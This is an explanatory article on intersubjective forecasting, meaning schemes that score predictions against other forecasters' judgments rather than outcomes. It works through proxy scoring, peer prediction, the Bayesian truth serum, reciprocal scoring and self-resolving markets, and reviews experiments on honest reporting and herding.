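# Intersubjective forecasting: scoring predictions against other forecasters instead of outcomes

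## Why score a forecast against other people's judgments?

Intersubjective scoring rewards forecasters by comparing their forecasts with other people's judgments instead of with actual outcomes. It is used for questions whose answers come too late to reward anyone, or never come, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, or how many lives a policy would have saved had a government adopted it. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed many versions since the early 2000s, and some forecasting tournaments now apply them to long-range risks, including those from AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures a silver standard and accuracy against actual outcomes the gold standard. They would trust intersubjective measures only where these reduce noise or bias in people's forecasts, or help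 to predict outcomes that can be checked.

### Scoring against outcomes

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, each person gives a probability, and the organisers declare the answer once the date in the question arrives. Nobody can score the forecasts until this last step, called resolution.

The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability she believes. The standard example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) doubles the score, and other authors subtract it from 1 so that higher is better, but neither change affects which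 report is best.

Suppose the forecaster believes 70%. If she reports 70%, she expects to lose 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 90% to look bold, she expects to lose 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, a person who believes p and reports r expects to lose p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term is the honest forecaster's expected loss, in the form that *U-Calibration* (2023) gives for this rule, and her report doesn't affect it. The second term is zero when she reports what she believes. If the organisers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square, she would exaggerate, because she would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 70% and only 0.30 by reporting 100%.

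Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who cares only about her expected score, and not its spread, does best by reporting honestly, whatever others report. For this reason, Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 methods, advises against scoring people by one another's reports whenever the truth is available.

### Questions that outcomes cannot settle in time

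The most familiar obstacle to scoring forecasts against outcomes is delay. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment project posed questions about the stability of national borders and of countries' nuclear-power status. According to *Long range subjective probability*, some of these became fully resolvable only in 2022. Lehmann points out that even a small chance of an eventual check preserves the incentive for honest forecasts in principle, because multiplying a proper scoring rule by a constant leaves it proper. But the expected reward shrinks, and with it the reason to work hard on the question. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) give the example of whether humanity will have travelled to Mars by 2030. They doubt that forecasters would have the patience to wait for their payment or the confidence that the system would still exist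 to make it. Delay also weakens the incentive to trade in markets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* considers a bet on whether America's economy will be larger than China's in 2100, where a trader who doubles her money over eighty years has earned less than 1% a year.

Policies raise a different difficulty, because the most useful question about a policy is usually what would happen with it and without it, and only one of the two will occur. Organisers can ask how many people will die of a disease if the government mandates masks and how many if it does not, then score the forecast whose condition is met. But the gap between the two forecasts does not measure the effect of the mandate, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Mandates may reduce deaths, but governments are also more likely to impose them when many people are dying, so a forecaster who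 is told there is a mandate will infer that the pandemic is probably bad.

Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Let a mild and a severe pandemic be equally likely.

| | Chance of a mandate | Deaths without a mandate | Deaths with a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild pandemic | 10% | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Severe pandemic | 90% | 600,000 | 500,000 |

Nine in ten mask mandates are issued during the severe pandemic, so a perfectly informed forecaster expects 458,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 150,000 if there isn't. A minister who took the difference would conclude that masks cause 308,000 deaths, although in this example they save lives in both pandemics, 60,000 on average.

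Karger and colleagues propose instead that the forecaster give a baseline forecast and a second forecast that assumes the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else held equal. She then has no reason to infer anything from the decision to adopt. Adoption has to be immediate because, if the mandate were to begin a year from now, she would again have to guess what the pandemic would look like by then. However, no outcome can resolve the comparison, because the government either acts or does not, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

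A third problem is that outcome scoring rewards forecasters for understating the risk of catastrophes that would prevent payment. In Lehmann's example, a manager asks a forecaster for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay her for accuracy when the quarter ends. If the firm fails, she gets nothing regardless of her forecast, so she cares only about her score if it survives. The lowest forecast scores best in that case, so her most profitable report is zero, even if she privately thinks the risk is 30%. Questions about a pandemic or war that could ruin both the payer and the forecaster have the same problem, and moving the payment date later doesn't fix it.

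### Human targets

In all of these cases, organisers can still observe what other people think. They can choose some human judgment as the target, score each forecast against it, and pay people for coming close.

The target may come from peers who are forecasting the same question now. It might be the average of everyone's answers or, in a method called reciprocal scoring, the median forecast of a separate team of skilled forecasters. Either is available almost at once. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock stress that teams can learn within days how well they predicted another team's 25-year forecasts, though this result reflects how well they understand the other team.

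Organisers can also score the people they pay against a reference group that they have reason to think is better informed. In a 2021 experiment, Karger and colleagues told members of the public recruited online that their scores would depend on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Because the participants are predicting the panel rather than one another, they cannot settle on a convenient number among themselves, and their best forecast depends on what they believe about the panel.

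Finally, a future panel will have seen events that today's forecasters have not. The organisers of LEAP, a panel of AI experts, have asked what share of its members in 2030 will choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress up to then. People may well disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but counting the members' votes will still settle the question. Astral Codex Ten sketches a market version for questions about 2100. Traders in 2095 would bet on the answer, traders in 2090 would bet on the 2095 market price, and so on back to the present in five-year steps, so that nobody has to lock money away for a lifetime.

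All these schemes descend from a newspaper competition that Keynes described in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936). He compared professional investment to a contest in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes nearest to the average preference of all the competitors. A sensible competitor ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick. Since the others are doing the same, she must work out "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", as reprinted in Chicago Booth's *Keynes’s ‘Beauty Contest’*. Keynes meant this as a criticism of markets. Designers of intersubjective scoring want the same guessing game to produce good forecasts, so they have to give players a reason to expect others to look for the truth.

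### Proxy scoring and the best report

Proxy scoring, the simplest form of the idea, uses an ordinary scoring rule but replaces the outcome with a crowd's combined forecast. In the quadratic version by Witkowski and colleagues, a forecast f scores 1 − (f − m)², where m is the crowd's combined forecast. They wanted the method for speed as much as for questions that resolve far in the future. For instance, an intelligence agency choosing among job candidates cannot wait until enough geopolitical questions have resolved to show who forecasts well.

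The constant makes no difference to behaviour, so take the payoff to be −(f − m)². The forecaster does not know m when she answers. Let μ be her expectation of it, the average of the values she thinks it might take, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The gap f − m is the sum of (f − μ) and (μ − m). When she squares that sum and averages over the possible values of m, the cross term disappears, because μ − m averages to zero. This leaves

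expected payoff = −(f − μ)² − (variance of m).

She cannot control the variance, and the first term reaches its minimum, zero, when f = μ. Her best report is therefore her expectation of the target, m. Her own probability for the event matters only through its effect on that expectation.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a disaster has a 20% chance of happening, but expects the panel's median to be 8%. Perhaps she has read something the panel has not, or thinks its members are complacent. Suppose also that she thinks the median is equally likely to be 4% or 12%. Her expected loss is 0.0016 if she reports 8%, all of it from variance in the median, and 0.016 if she reports her real belief. She therefore scores best by reporting 8%, and people who read the results won't learn that she believed the chance was 20%.

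This is herding, which means moving a forecast away from one's own belief and toward what one expects others to say. She can do it without seeing any other forecasts. If she had instead concluded that the panel knew better and lowered her own estimate to 8%, that would be learning, and her report would be honest.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock model a forecaster who cares about the truth as well as money. She suffers a loss α(f − θ)² when her forecast f misses the truth θ, and a further loss π(f − m)² when it misses the other forecasters' average m. Her best report is a weighted average of her own estimate, with weight α/(α + π), and the forecast she expects from others, with weight π/(α + π). With equal weights, the person in the example would report 14%. If the prize counted three times as much as the truth, she would report 11%. In the model, a bigger prize leads to more effort, but it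 also pulls the report further from her belief whenever her own estimate differs from the forecast she expects from others.

The two numbers are equal when the forecaster's expectation of the target equals her own probability. Witkowski and colleagues prove that the quadratic proxy rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy's mean equals the true probability. The proxy doesn't have to equal that probability in any single case. Ordinary Brier scoring is a special case in which the proxy is the actual outcome, which is always 0 or 1 but has the true probability as its mean.

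One way to meet the condition is to use a target whose makers know everything the forecaster knows and more, and use that information well. If a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance, for example, the panel might be about to read a report she has not seen, which will move any sensible reader to either 50% or 10%. For her 20% to be coherent, she must give the first result a 25% chance and the second 75%, so the panel's expected forecast is also 20%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reach a similar result with a model in which each forecaster receives one unbiased piece of evidence and nobody starts with a prior leaning, so each person's own estimate is also her best guess of everyone else's. Neither argument covers a forecaster who has evidence that the target's makers lack, or who thinks they are biased, although hers is often the forecast an organiser would most like to hear.

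A future panel comes close to the ideal if its members will recognise the truth when they see it. Even small doubts about whether they will substantially change which forecast scores best, as the blogger titotal shows in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 23% chance, and expects 49 of 57 panelists to vote "rapid" if it happens and 13 to do so if it doesn't. The expected vote is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 panelists, more than a third of the panel. The problem is worst for rare events. If each panelist has a 1% chance of voting the wrong way, a forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance should predict that about 2% of the panel will say it happened, double her real estimate.

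Crowd forecasts do not meet the condition exactly. Witkowski and colleagues concede that any such proxy will be slightly biased in practice, but a forecaster would have to know the direction of the bias to exploit it. They tested how well proxy scores identify the better forecasters, using 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. Their proxy was the crowd's average pushed away from 50%, so that an average of 70% became 84%. With 30 questions, proxy scores identified the better of two forecasters an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than outcome scores, probably because a handful of yes-or-no results is noisy. But the researchers computed these scores afterwards, from forecasts that people had made without any proxy-based reward. The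 result supports using proxy scores to rank people who are already trying to be right, but it doesn't show how they would behave if their pay depended on the proxy.

When forecasters are scored against each other's forecasts, their behaviour is harder to predict because the target depends on what they report, and each of them is trying to work out what the others will say. The outcome to look for is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no forecaster gains by changing only their own. If all the forecasters share the same evidence, reporting what they believe is an equilibrium. But so is everyone writing 5% without doing any research, since the median will be 5% and anyone who did the research and said 20% would score worse. Scoring against outcomes doesn't create this second equilibrium. Peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and reciprocal scoring are, in large part, attempts to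 get forecasters to settle on the honest one.

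## How do the main methods reward an honest forecast?

The crudest way to reward people without an outcome is to reward them when their answers match. In 2004 von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game in which two players see the same picture and score if they type the same label. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably doesn't know the species. Waggoner and Chen later proved that simple matching can at best bring out what everybody already knows. The methods below are meant to reward people for reporting the rest of what they know, and each depends on assumptions about what the participants believe about one another.

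### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes peer prediction, mainly as a way to get honest reviews of products, papers and proposals, but also for cases where the outcome is too distant to motivate anyone now. Each rater reports only what she observed, known as her signal. The organisers turn her report into a probability forecast of what another rater will report, and score that forecast with a proper scoring rule once the other report arrives.

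Suppose a vaccine programme is equally likely to be on course or in trouble, and experts assess it. Each expert has an 80% chance of forming a high opinion if the programme is on course, and a 30% chance if it is in trouble. An expert who forms a high opinion should think the programme 73% likely to be on course (0.5 × 0.8 / 0.55). The chance that a peer also formed a high opinion is then 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3, or 66%. An expert with a low opinion should think the programme 22% likely to be on course and a peer 41% likely to have a high opinion.

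The organisers do this arithmetic, so the expert only has to say "high" or "low". If she says "high", they enter a 66% forecast that her peer will say "high", and if she says "low", they enter 41%. Under squared error, and with an honest peer, her expected losses are:

| | Says "high" | Says "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Has a high opinion | 0.223 | 0.287 |
| Has a low opinion | 0.306 | 0.242 |

In both rows, she loses less by reporting honestly. The advantage over simple matching is clearer in the paper's example, where a good product pleases 85% of raters and a bad one 45%. A rater who had a bad experience still thinks it 54% likely that the next rater had a good one, so if the organisers paid for matching, she would report a good experience. Under peer prediction with a logarithmic score, where higher is better, she expects −0.69 if she reports the bad experience and −0.75 if she doesn't. The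 honest report scores better because it leads the organisers to enter a 54% forecast of a good review, which is what she believes, while a false one would lead them to enter 71%.

Larger payments can also motivate experts to investigate. In the vaccine example, an expert who says "high" without investigating expects to lose 0.260, while one who investigates and reports honestly expects to lose 0.232. If investigating costs her $10 of time, the organisers have to charge about $350 per unit of squared error to make it worthwhile. They can then add a fixed payment so that no expert loses money, and neither change makes lying more attractive.

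Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if raters care only about their expected payment, their signals are independent once the product's quality is fixed, and different signals lead to different forecasts of a peer's report. Raters must also share a prior, meaning that they start with the same probabilities for each level of quality and for each signal at that level. The organisers must know this prior too.

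Organisers can get the prior slightly wrong and still reward honesty. Under squared error, the expert prefers the report whose forecast, 66% for "high" or 41% for "low", is closer to her own estimate of the chance that a peer has a high opinion. But if she has a low opinion and still thinks a peer is 55% likely to have a high one, she will say "high", because 55% is closer to 66%. Organisers can estimate the prior for restaurants or films from past reviews, but they have no such record for an unprecedented technology or war.

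### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Dražen Prelec published a method in *Science* that doesn't require the organisers to know the prior. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. For a numerical forecast, respondents must choose among ranges, such as "below 1%" and "1% to 10%".

Call the actual share of people who choose answer k x̄ₖ, and the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share ȳₖ. (To find a geometric mean, average the logarithms and convert back.) A respondent who chooses answer k, and who predicts a share yⱼ for each answer j, receives

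score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + w × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

The first term is the information score, which is positive when her answer is more common than people predicted. The second is the prediction score, which is zero if her predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise. The organisers choose its weight, w.

Suppose 40% of respondents answer yes and predict 40% yes, while the other 60% answer no and predict 25% yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for yes is 0.4^0.4 × 0.25^0.6, or 0.302, and for no it is 0.686. With w = 1, the scores are:

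| | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered yes | ln(0.4 / 0.302) = 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Answered no | ln(0.6 / 0.686) = −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.19 |

The minority wins because its answer was more common than the crowd expected. With equal weights, the group's gains and losses always cancel, so the organisers pay nothing beyond any fixed fee.

When they reply, respondents don't know which answer will score best, but they know their own opinion, and under a common prior this is evidence about what other people think. The predictions in the example fit a shared starting expectation that about 29% will say yes. People who lean yes raise the figure to 40%, and people who lean no lower it to 25%. Each person therefore expects the crowd as a whole to underestimate how many people share her answer, so she expects her honest answer to score best.

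The same holds for the vaccine experts. In a large group of honest peers, an expert whose opinion is "low" expects an information score of 0.12 if she says "low" and −0.29 if she says "high". The organisers no longer need to know the 80% and 30% figures, although the experts still do.

Honest answers may no longer earn the highest expected score if people don't share a prior. A specialist might think that few people share her view and that everyone else will overestimate how many do. She would then expect a negative information score for saying what she believes. The proof also requires many respondents. In a group of ten, one person who switches her answer moves the actual share by ten percentage points, so she partly controls the numbers that determine her score. Witkowski and Parkes published a version for small groups in 2012.

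### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to choose an answer instead of to pay people. It selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the crowd predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said "yes", probably because they knew it as a large and historic city in the state. Those who said "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said "no" presumably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than predicted, so the rule correctly selects "no".

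To explain why this works, Prelec and colleagues imagine respondents who know that 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 67% would if it were not, but who don't know which is the case. Every sensible prediction then lies between 67% and 95%. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 67% actually say yes, which is below the average prediction. They compare this with a question about Columbia, which is the capital of South Carolina. For that question, 67% would say yes if Columbia were the capital and 17% would if it were not.

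| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for both questions, so no formula that uses only these can get both right. The predictions provide the information needed to tell the two questions apart.

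According to *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), the chance that the rule finds the correct answer approaches 1 as the crowd grows, even if the average member does worse than a random guess. This only holds if the crowd's combined evidence is enough to identify the answer. For forecasts, Prelec and colleagues recommend asking what is more likely "given current evidence", because the rule can only find the answer that the evidence favours. If the evidence about the next century is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer will be wrong.

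### Reciprocal scoring

Lehmann warns that incentives fail when people don't understand how their answers affect their pay, and most of the methods in the review are hard to explain. Reciprocal scoring is an exception. Organisers can ask each forecaster to predict the other team's median and tell her that she will earn more the closer she comes.

Karger and colleagues recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into teams that don't communicate. Forecasters share evidence with their teammates, but each submits her own forecast. Her bonus shrinks in proportion to the squared distance between that forecast and the other team's median. A few extreme forecasts can't move the median much. Keeping the teams apart makes it harder for people to agree on a number in advance.

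Choosing the right forecasters can help rule out equilibria in which nobody does the research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and who win a prize only if all three give the same number. There is an equilibrium in which they all say zero without doing any work, another in which they all say 100 million after a quick search, and a third in which they all say 500 million after serious modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect that they would reach the same figure if they did it too, only 500 million remains an equilibrium.

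A forecaster may also have evidence that the other team lacks, in which case she would score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. However, a member who finds the evidence must also persuade enough teammates to shift the team's median.

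The version of the model in which forecasters care about both the truth and the prize shows how much effort a prize can induce. A forecaster who puts in effort e gets an unbiased estimate with variance 1/e. Forecasters' errors are independent, so in a very large group they cancel out and the average forecast equals the truth. Organisers can therefore reward closeness to the average and in effect reward closeness to the truth, which they can't observe.

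A forecaster who puts in effort e has an expected loss from imprecision of (α + π)/e, where α and π are again the weights on the truth and the prize. If each unit of effort adds c to her total loss, her best choice is e = √((α + π)/c). If the organisers raise the prize until α + π is four times as large, she will therefore double her effort, which halves the variance of her estimate.

Real forecasters, unlike those in this model, usually share some opinion before they do any research, and this gives them a reason to herd. Suppose everyone begins with an estimate of 100 million pandemic deaths and gives equal weight to that number and to her own research. One forecaster's research points to 300 million, so her estimate is now 200 million. She expects the other team's research to centre on 200 million too, but its members will average that with the initial 100 million, so she expects their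 median estimate to be 150 million.

If only the prize matters to her, she reports 150 million. If she thinks the others will lower their forecasts in the same way, she reports 125 million, and repeating this reasoning brings her down to 100 million, the number they all had before doing any research. This is the same as the lynx problem, but the distortion is smaller when forecasters also care about the truth. If they all give the truth and the prize equal weight, she reports about 167 million. Reciprocal scoring therefore relies on forecasters who want to be right, or whose evidence is strong enough to outweigh what they believed at the start.

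### Self-resolving markets

In reciprocal scoring, a forecaster's bonus depends on the median forecast of another team, which never sees the forecaster's own prediction. A forecaster with unusual evidence therefore has to guess whether that team has found it too. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) propose a market in which the person who sets the target has seen every earlier forecast. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) had already experimented with markets that need no outside event to pay out, in *Self-resolving information markets*, but Srinivasan and colleagues were the first to design one in which honesty is provably an equilibrium.

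Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the previous forecasts, adds whatever she knows, and reports a new probability. After every report the market closes with some small fixed probability. The last few traders, k of them, receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money according to how much she improved on the forecast before hers, with the market's final forecast taking the place of the outcome. If the previous forecast was p, hers is q and the final one is r, she receives

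r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A trader's payoff is the cross-entropy between the final forecast and the previous one, minus the cross-entropy between the final forecast and her own. Cross-entropy is a standard measure of how badly one probability forecast fits another. Suppose a trader moves the market from 50% to 70%. If the final forecast is 80%, she gains 0.17, and if it is 40%, she loses 0.17. A trader who repeats the previous forecast gets nothing.

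As with proxy scoring, a trader does best by reporting what she expects the target to be. If she reports honestly and later traders believe her, this expectation equals her own belief, because they will have all her information.

But because later traders can see her report, she may be able to mislead them. In an example by Srinivasan and colleagues, the market stands at 50%, and the first trader's evidence can lead her to either 49% or 99%. The second trader knows almost nothing and sets the final forecast. If the first trader believes 49% and reports it, the second trader stays near 49%, and her cross-entropy score is −0.69. If she reports 99% instead, the second trader believes her, and her score is about −0.06. She scores higher by lying because agreement on a confident forecast scores higher than agreement on an uncertain one.

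The remedy is distance. If many traders with evidence of their own come between her and the final forecast, they will correct most of the effect of her lie. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between her belief and the final forecast she expects, whether she lies or not, is at most

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ,

where k is now the number of later traders, η is the lowest probability that any signal can have, and δ measures how well each trader's evidence separates the two possible outcomes. The last factor shrinks quickly as k grows. If each trader has evidence like that of the vaccine experts, η is 0.2 and δ is about 0.14, and 32 later traders keep the gap below one percentage point.

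Exact honesty can need fewer people. The vaccine experts have only two possible signals, so their only believable lie is to claim the opposite one. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 12 later traders are enough to make that lie unprofitable. When traders' evidence can differ in tiny ways, small lies are harder to rule out, and the organisers may not know how fine these differences are. In that case they can choose k so that nobody expects to gain more than a small amount, ε, by lying. This approximate equilibrium is enough for forecasters who would rather tell the truth unless they expect to gain noticeably more by lying.

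The random closing time deals with a problem that Miller and colleagues had noticed when raters report in sequence. The last rater's report isn't compared with anyone's, so she has no reason to take care. That makes her report a poor target for the rater before her, which weakens his incentive too, and so on back through the sequence. In the market, no trader knows whether she is near the end. If the organisers want about 100 traders to be paid by score and 12 by flat fee, they set the closing probability at 1 in 112. Each trader then has roughly a 10% chance of being paid the flat fee.

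The proof assumes that traders share a common prior, care only about expected payment, and know that all the others are rational. It also assumes that their evidence is independent once the outcome is fixed. The standard guarantee of honesty in ordinary prediction markets needs this independence too, but there the real outcome eventually exposes a false report. In a self-resolving market, only later traders can expose it. If 32 of them have all read the same few reports, they bring far less new evidence than the formula assumes, and an early trader's lie may still affect the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the case where evidence takes effort to gather for later work.

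## Do forecasters become more accurate under these rules, or do they herd?

Each vaccine expert does best by being honest if she expects the others to be honest. But they could all say "high" regardless of what they think. The organisers would then enter a 66.4% forecast that a peer will say "high". Since the peer always would, each expert would lose (1 − 0.664)², or 0.113, compared with an average of 0.232 when everyone is honest. An expert who said "low" while the others said "high" would lose 0.347, so everyone saying "high" is also an equilibrium. If the organisers charge $350 per unit of error to make a $10 investigation worthwhile, each expert is about $50 better off when everyone says "high" than when everyone is honest, because she loses about $41 less and skips the investigation.

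Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, prove that almost every method without an outcome to check against has uninformative equilibria, in which reports don't depend on what anyone has observed. Designers can at least make these equilibria pay less by asking each forecaster several questions, as *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) and related papers do. A forecaster then earns money only if she agrees with a peer more often on the same question than on different ones, so forecasters who always say "high" earn nothing. These designs need a supply of similar questions, and, as Lehmann points out, they can't detect a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they saw.

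People may also coordinate on something they can all see with little effort, such as a headline figure. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) explains that this can pay better than careful work because people who copy the same label always match, even on questions where careful study would sometimes lead them to disagree. Organisers could check a random share of the answers against the truth. But for many peer-prediction methods, making careful work the best-paid equilibrium takes at least as many checks as a simpler scheme that pays a flat fee for every unchecked answer.

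### Withheld evidence and shared bias

Forecasters can settle on a wrong answer without trying to cheat. In a drug-trial version of an example by Waggoner and Chen, two people each say whether a drug works, and each earns $1 if they agree. The drug has a 40% chance of doing nothing, a 35% chance of working weakly and a 25% chance of working strongly. The first person's test detects any effect, while the second person's detects only a strong one.

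If the second person finds no strong effect, she thinks there is a 53% chance that the drug does nothing, so her honest answer is "no". When the first person's test is positive, he knows that the drug works, but he also thinks there is a 58% chance that her test found no strong effect and that she will say "no". He therefore says "no" as well. Once she works out that he will say "no" whatever his test shows, she also says "no" whatever hers shows, so both say "no" even when the drug works strongly and both of them know it.

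This can happen when the question asks for the most likely answer or for a median. If it asks for an average and the penalty is squared distance, Waggoner and Chen show that the same reasoning leads to the estimate that common knowledge supports. The pandemic forecaster who lowered her estimate to 100 million deaths reasoned this way. Waggoner and Chen also prove that no method can guarantee anything better than common knowledge unless it makes assumptions about how the participants' information is related. Peer prediction and the truth serum do better in theory because they make such assumptions.

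A bias that all forecasters share doesn't affect anyone's score, because it shifts the target as much as the forecasts. If both teams in a reciprocal-scoring tournament underestimate deaths by 100,000, they score as well as if they had been right. A member who notices the error and corrects it will score worse than her colleagues. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, imagine twenty equally skilled forecasters, nineteen of whom rely on the same information and give the same answer. Proxy scoring would rank the twentieth last, even though she may know something the others don't and the crowd would gain most from listening to her.

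### Safeguards in reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues concede that people could game their method and offer several remedies. The first is to include one forecaster who is known to work hard, like Anna in the three-person example. One is enough there because nobody wins unless all three answers match. But the version they recommend rewards forecasters for being close to the other team's median. If eleven members of a team of twelve write 5% without doing any research, and Anna does the research and writes 20%, the median is still 5%. The other team would score best by writing 5% too. So forecasters have to believe that most of the other team is diligent, not just one member.

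They address the problem of private evidence by using large teams, since someone on a team of 50 will almost certainly find a fact that each member has a 10% chance of finding. But on average only five people will find it, which is too few to move the team's median much. The chance that a majority of 26 find it independently is about one in ten trillion, so the finders would have to persuade their teammates. The 10% figure is also high for obscure evidence. If each member's chance is 1%, there is a 61% chance that all 50 miss it. Even at 10% each, a team of 12, the size that Karger and colleagues used in practice, has a 28% chance of missing it.

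To deal with bias, they recommend recruiting people with strong records, since a forecaster has little reason to adjust for the errors of people she trusts. But those records mostly come from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and a group that is well calibrated on such questions could still share a bias about the next century. To prevent cheating, they would hide who is on which team, or score each forecaster against several teams. This makes it harder for friends to agree on a number, but two strangers can still pick the same published estimate. Their remedies for laziness are more convincing because some, such as having outside judges award prizes for written reasoning, don't rely on the other team.

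### An experiment with peer prediction

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reported the first controlled test of whether people settle on the honest equilibrium. About 2,000 online workers played a game set on Halloween. The players in each group visited the same house, and each secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears. One type of house gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, so a player's own sweet was a clue to what the others had. Each player then claimed to have received one of the two sweets, and her payment depended on her claim and the others' claims. The players couldn't communicate, but they played at least 20 rounds and saw a summary of earlier claims.

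In the first version, players earned an average of $0.91 if everyone was honest and $1.50 if everyone claimed M&M's. The share of groups in which all three players always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, and only about 5% of groups ended up honest. The researchers then made both kinds of unanimous answer pay $1.50, hoping that players wouldn't know which to choose. Instead, 36% of groups settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. In exit surveys, players said they did this deliberately.

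Next, the researchers tried four-player rules based on work by Jurca and Faltings. In one version, unanimous answers were no longer an equilibrium. In another, unanimous answers earned only $0.15, compared with $0.50 for honesty. Few groups coordinated on a single answer under these rules, but none settled on honesty, and many players seemed to answer more or less at random. When the researchers paid people $0.90 whatever they said, two thirds told the truth in every round.

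The comparison favours the flat fee because telling the truth in this game takes no effort. A forecaster on a flat fee can be honest, but she has no financial reason to do research. The repeated rounds also gave players time to learn to coordinate, which a forecaster who answers a question only once doesn't have. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* cites a 2014 experiment by Faltings and colleagues in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem. Still, *Trick or Treat* shows that people can find these equilibria without talking to each other.

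### Tests of reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues got more encouraging results in their June 2021 experiment with the superforecaster panel. They asked 1,284 members of the public ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. One group competed for $100 prizes based on Brier scores. A second group competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the panel's. In a control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

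The researchers' main measure was the squared error of each person's central forecast, rescaled so that the control group's average was zero. Lower scores are better. The secondary measure also included errors in the low and high estimates that people gave to express their uncertainty.

| | Control | Reciprocal scoring | Brier scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, main measure | −0.34 | −0.52 | −0.53 |
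| Median error, secondary measure | −0.32 | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| Median minutes spent | 37 | 44 | 41 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring, and both clearly beat the control group. On the secondary measure, Brier scoring did better (p = 0.03), and reciprocal scoring achieved about two thirds of Brier scoring's improvement over the control group. The difference could be chance, or it could mean that people scored against a panel take less care over how uncertain they should be.

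The experiment didn't test whether participants would herd. Lehmann objects that they were predicting superforecasters' forecasts rather than each other's, which makes the set-up closer to proxy scoring. An ordinary participant probably assumed the panel knew better than she did, in which case her best guess about the panel was also her best guess about the truth. Two teams of equal skill have less reason to defer to each other. Lehmann adds that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding.

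The second study by Karger and colleagues did use two teams that predicted each other. In August 2020, about two dozen forecasters with strong records spent two weeks predicting how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first with no change in policy and then under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order by expected lives saved in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83. They thought a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives that year, more than 40,000, and they ranked a $20 billion vaccine prize last.

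This agreement shows that another team of similar people would probably give similar advice, but both teams were reading the same models and news reports, so they could easily have made the same mistakes. A later study of European regions supports part of the ranking, since it also found that bans on large gatherings did relatively little. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than many measures the United States adopted.

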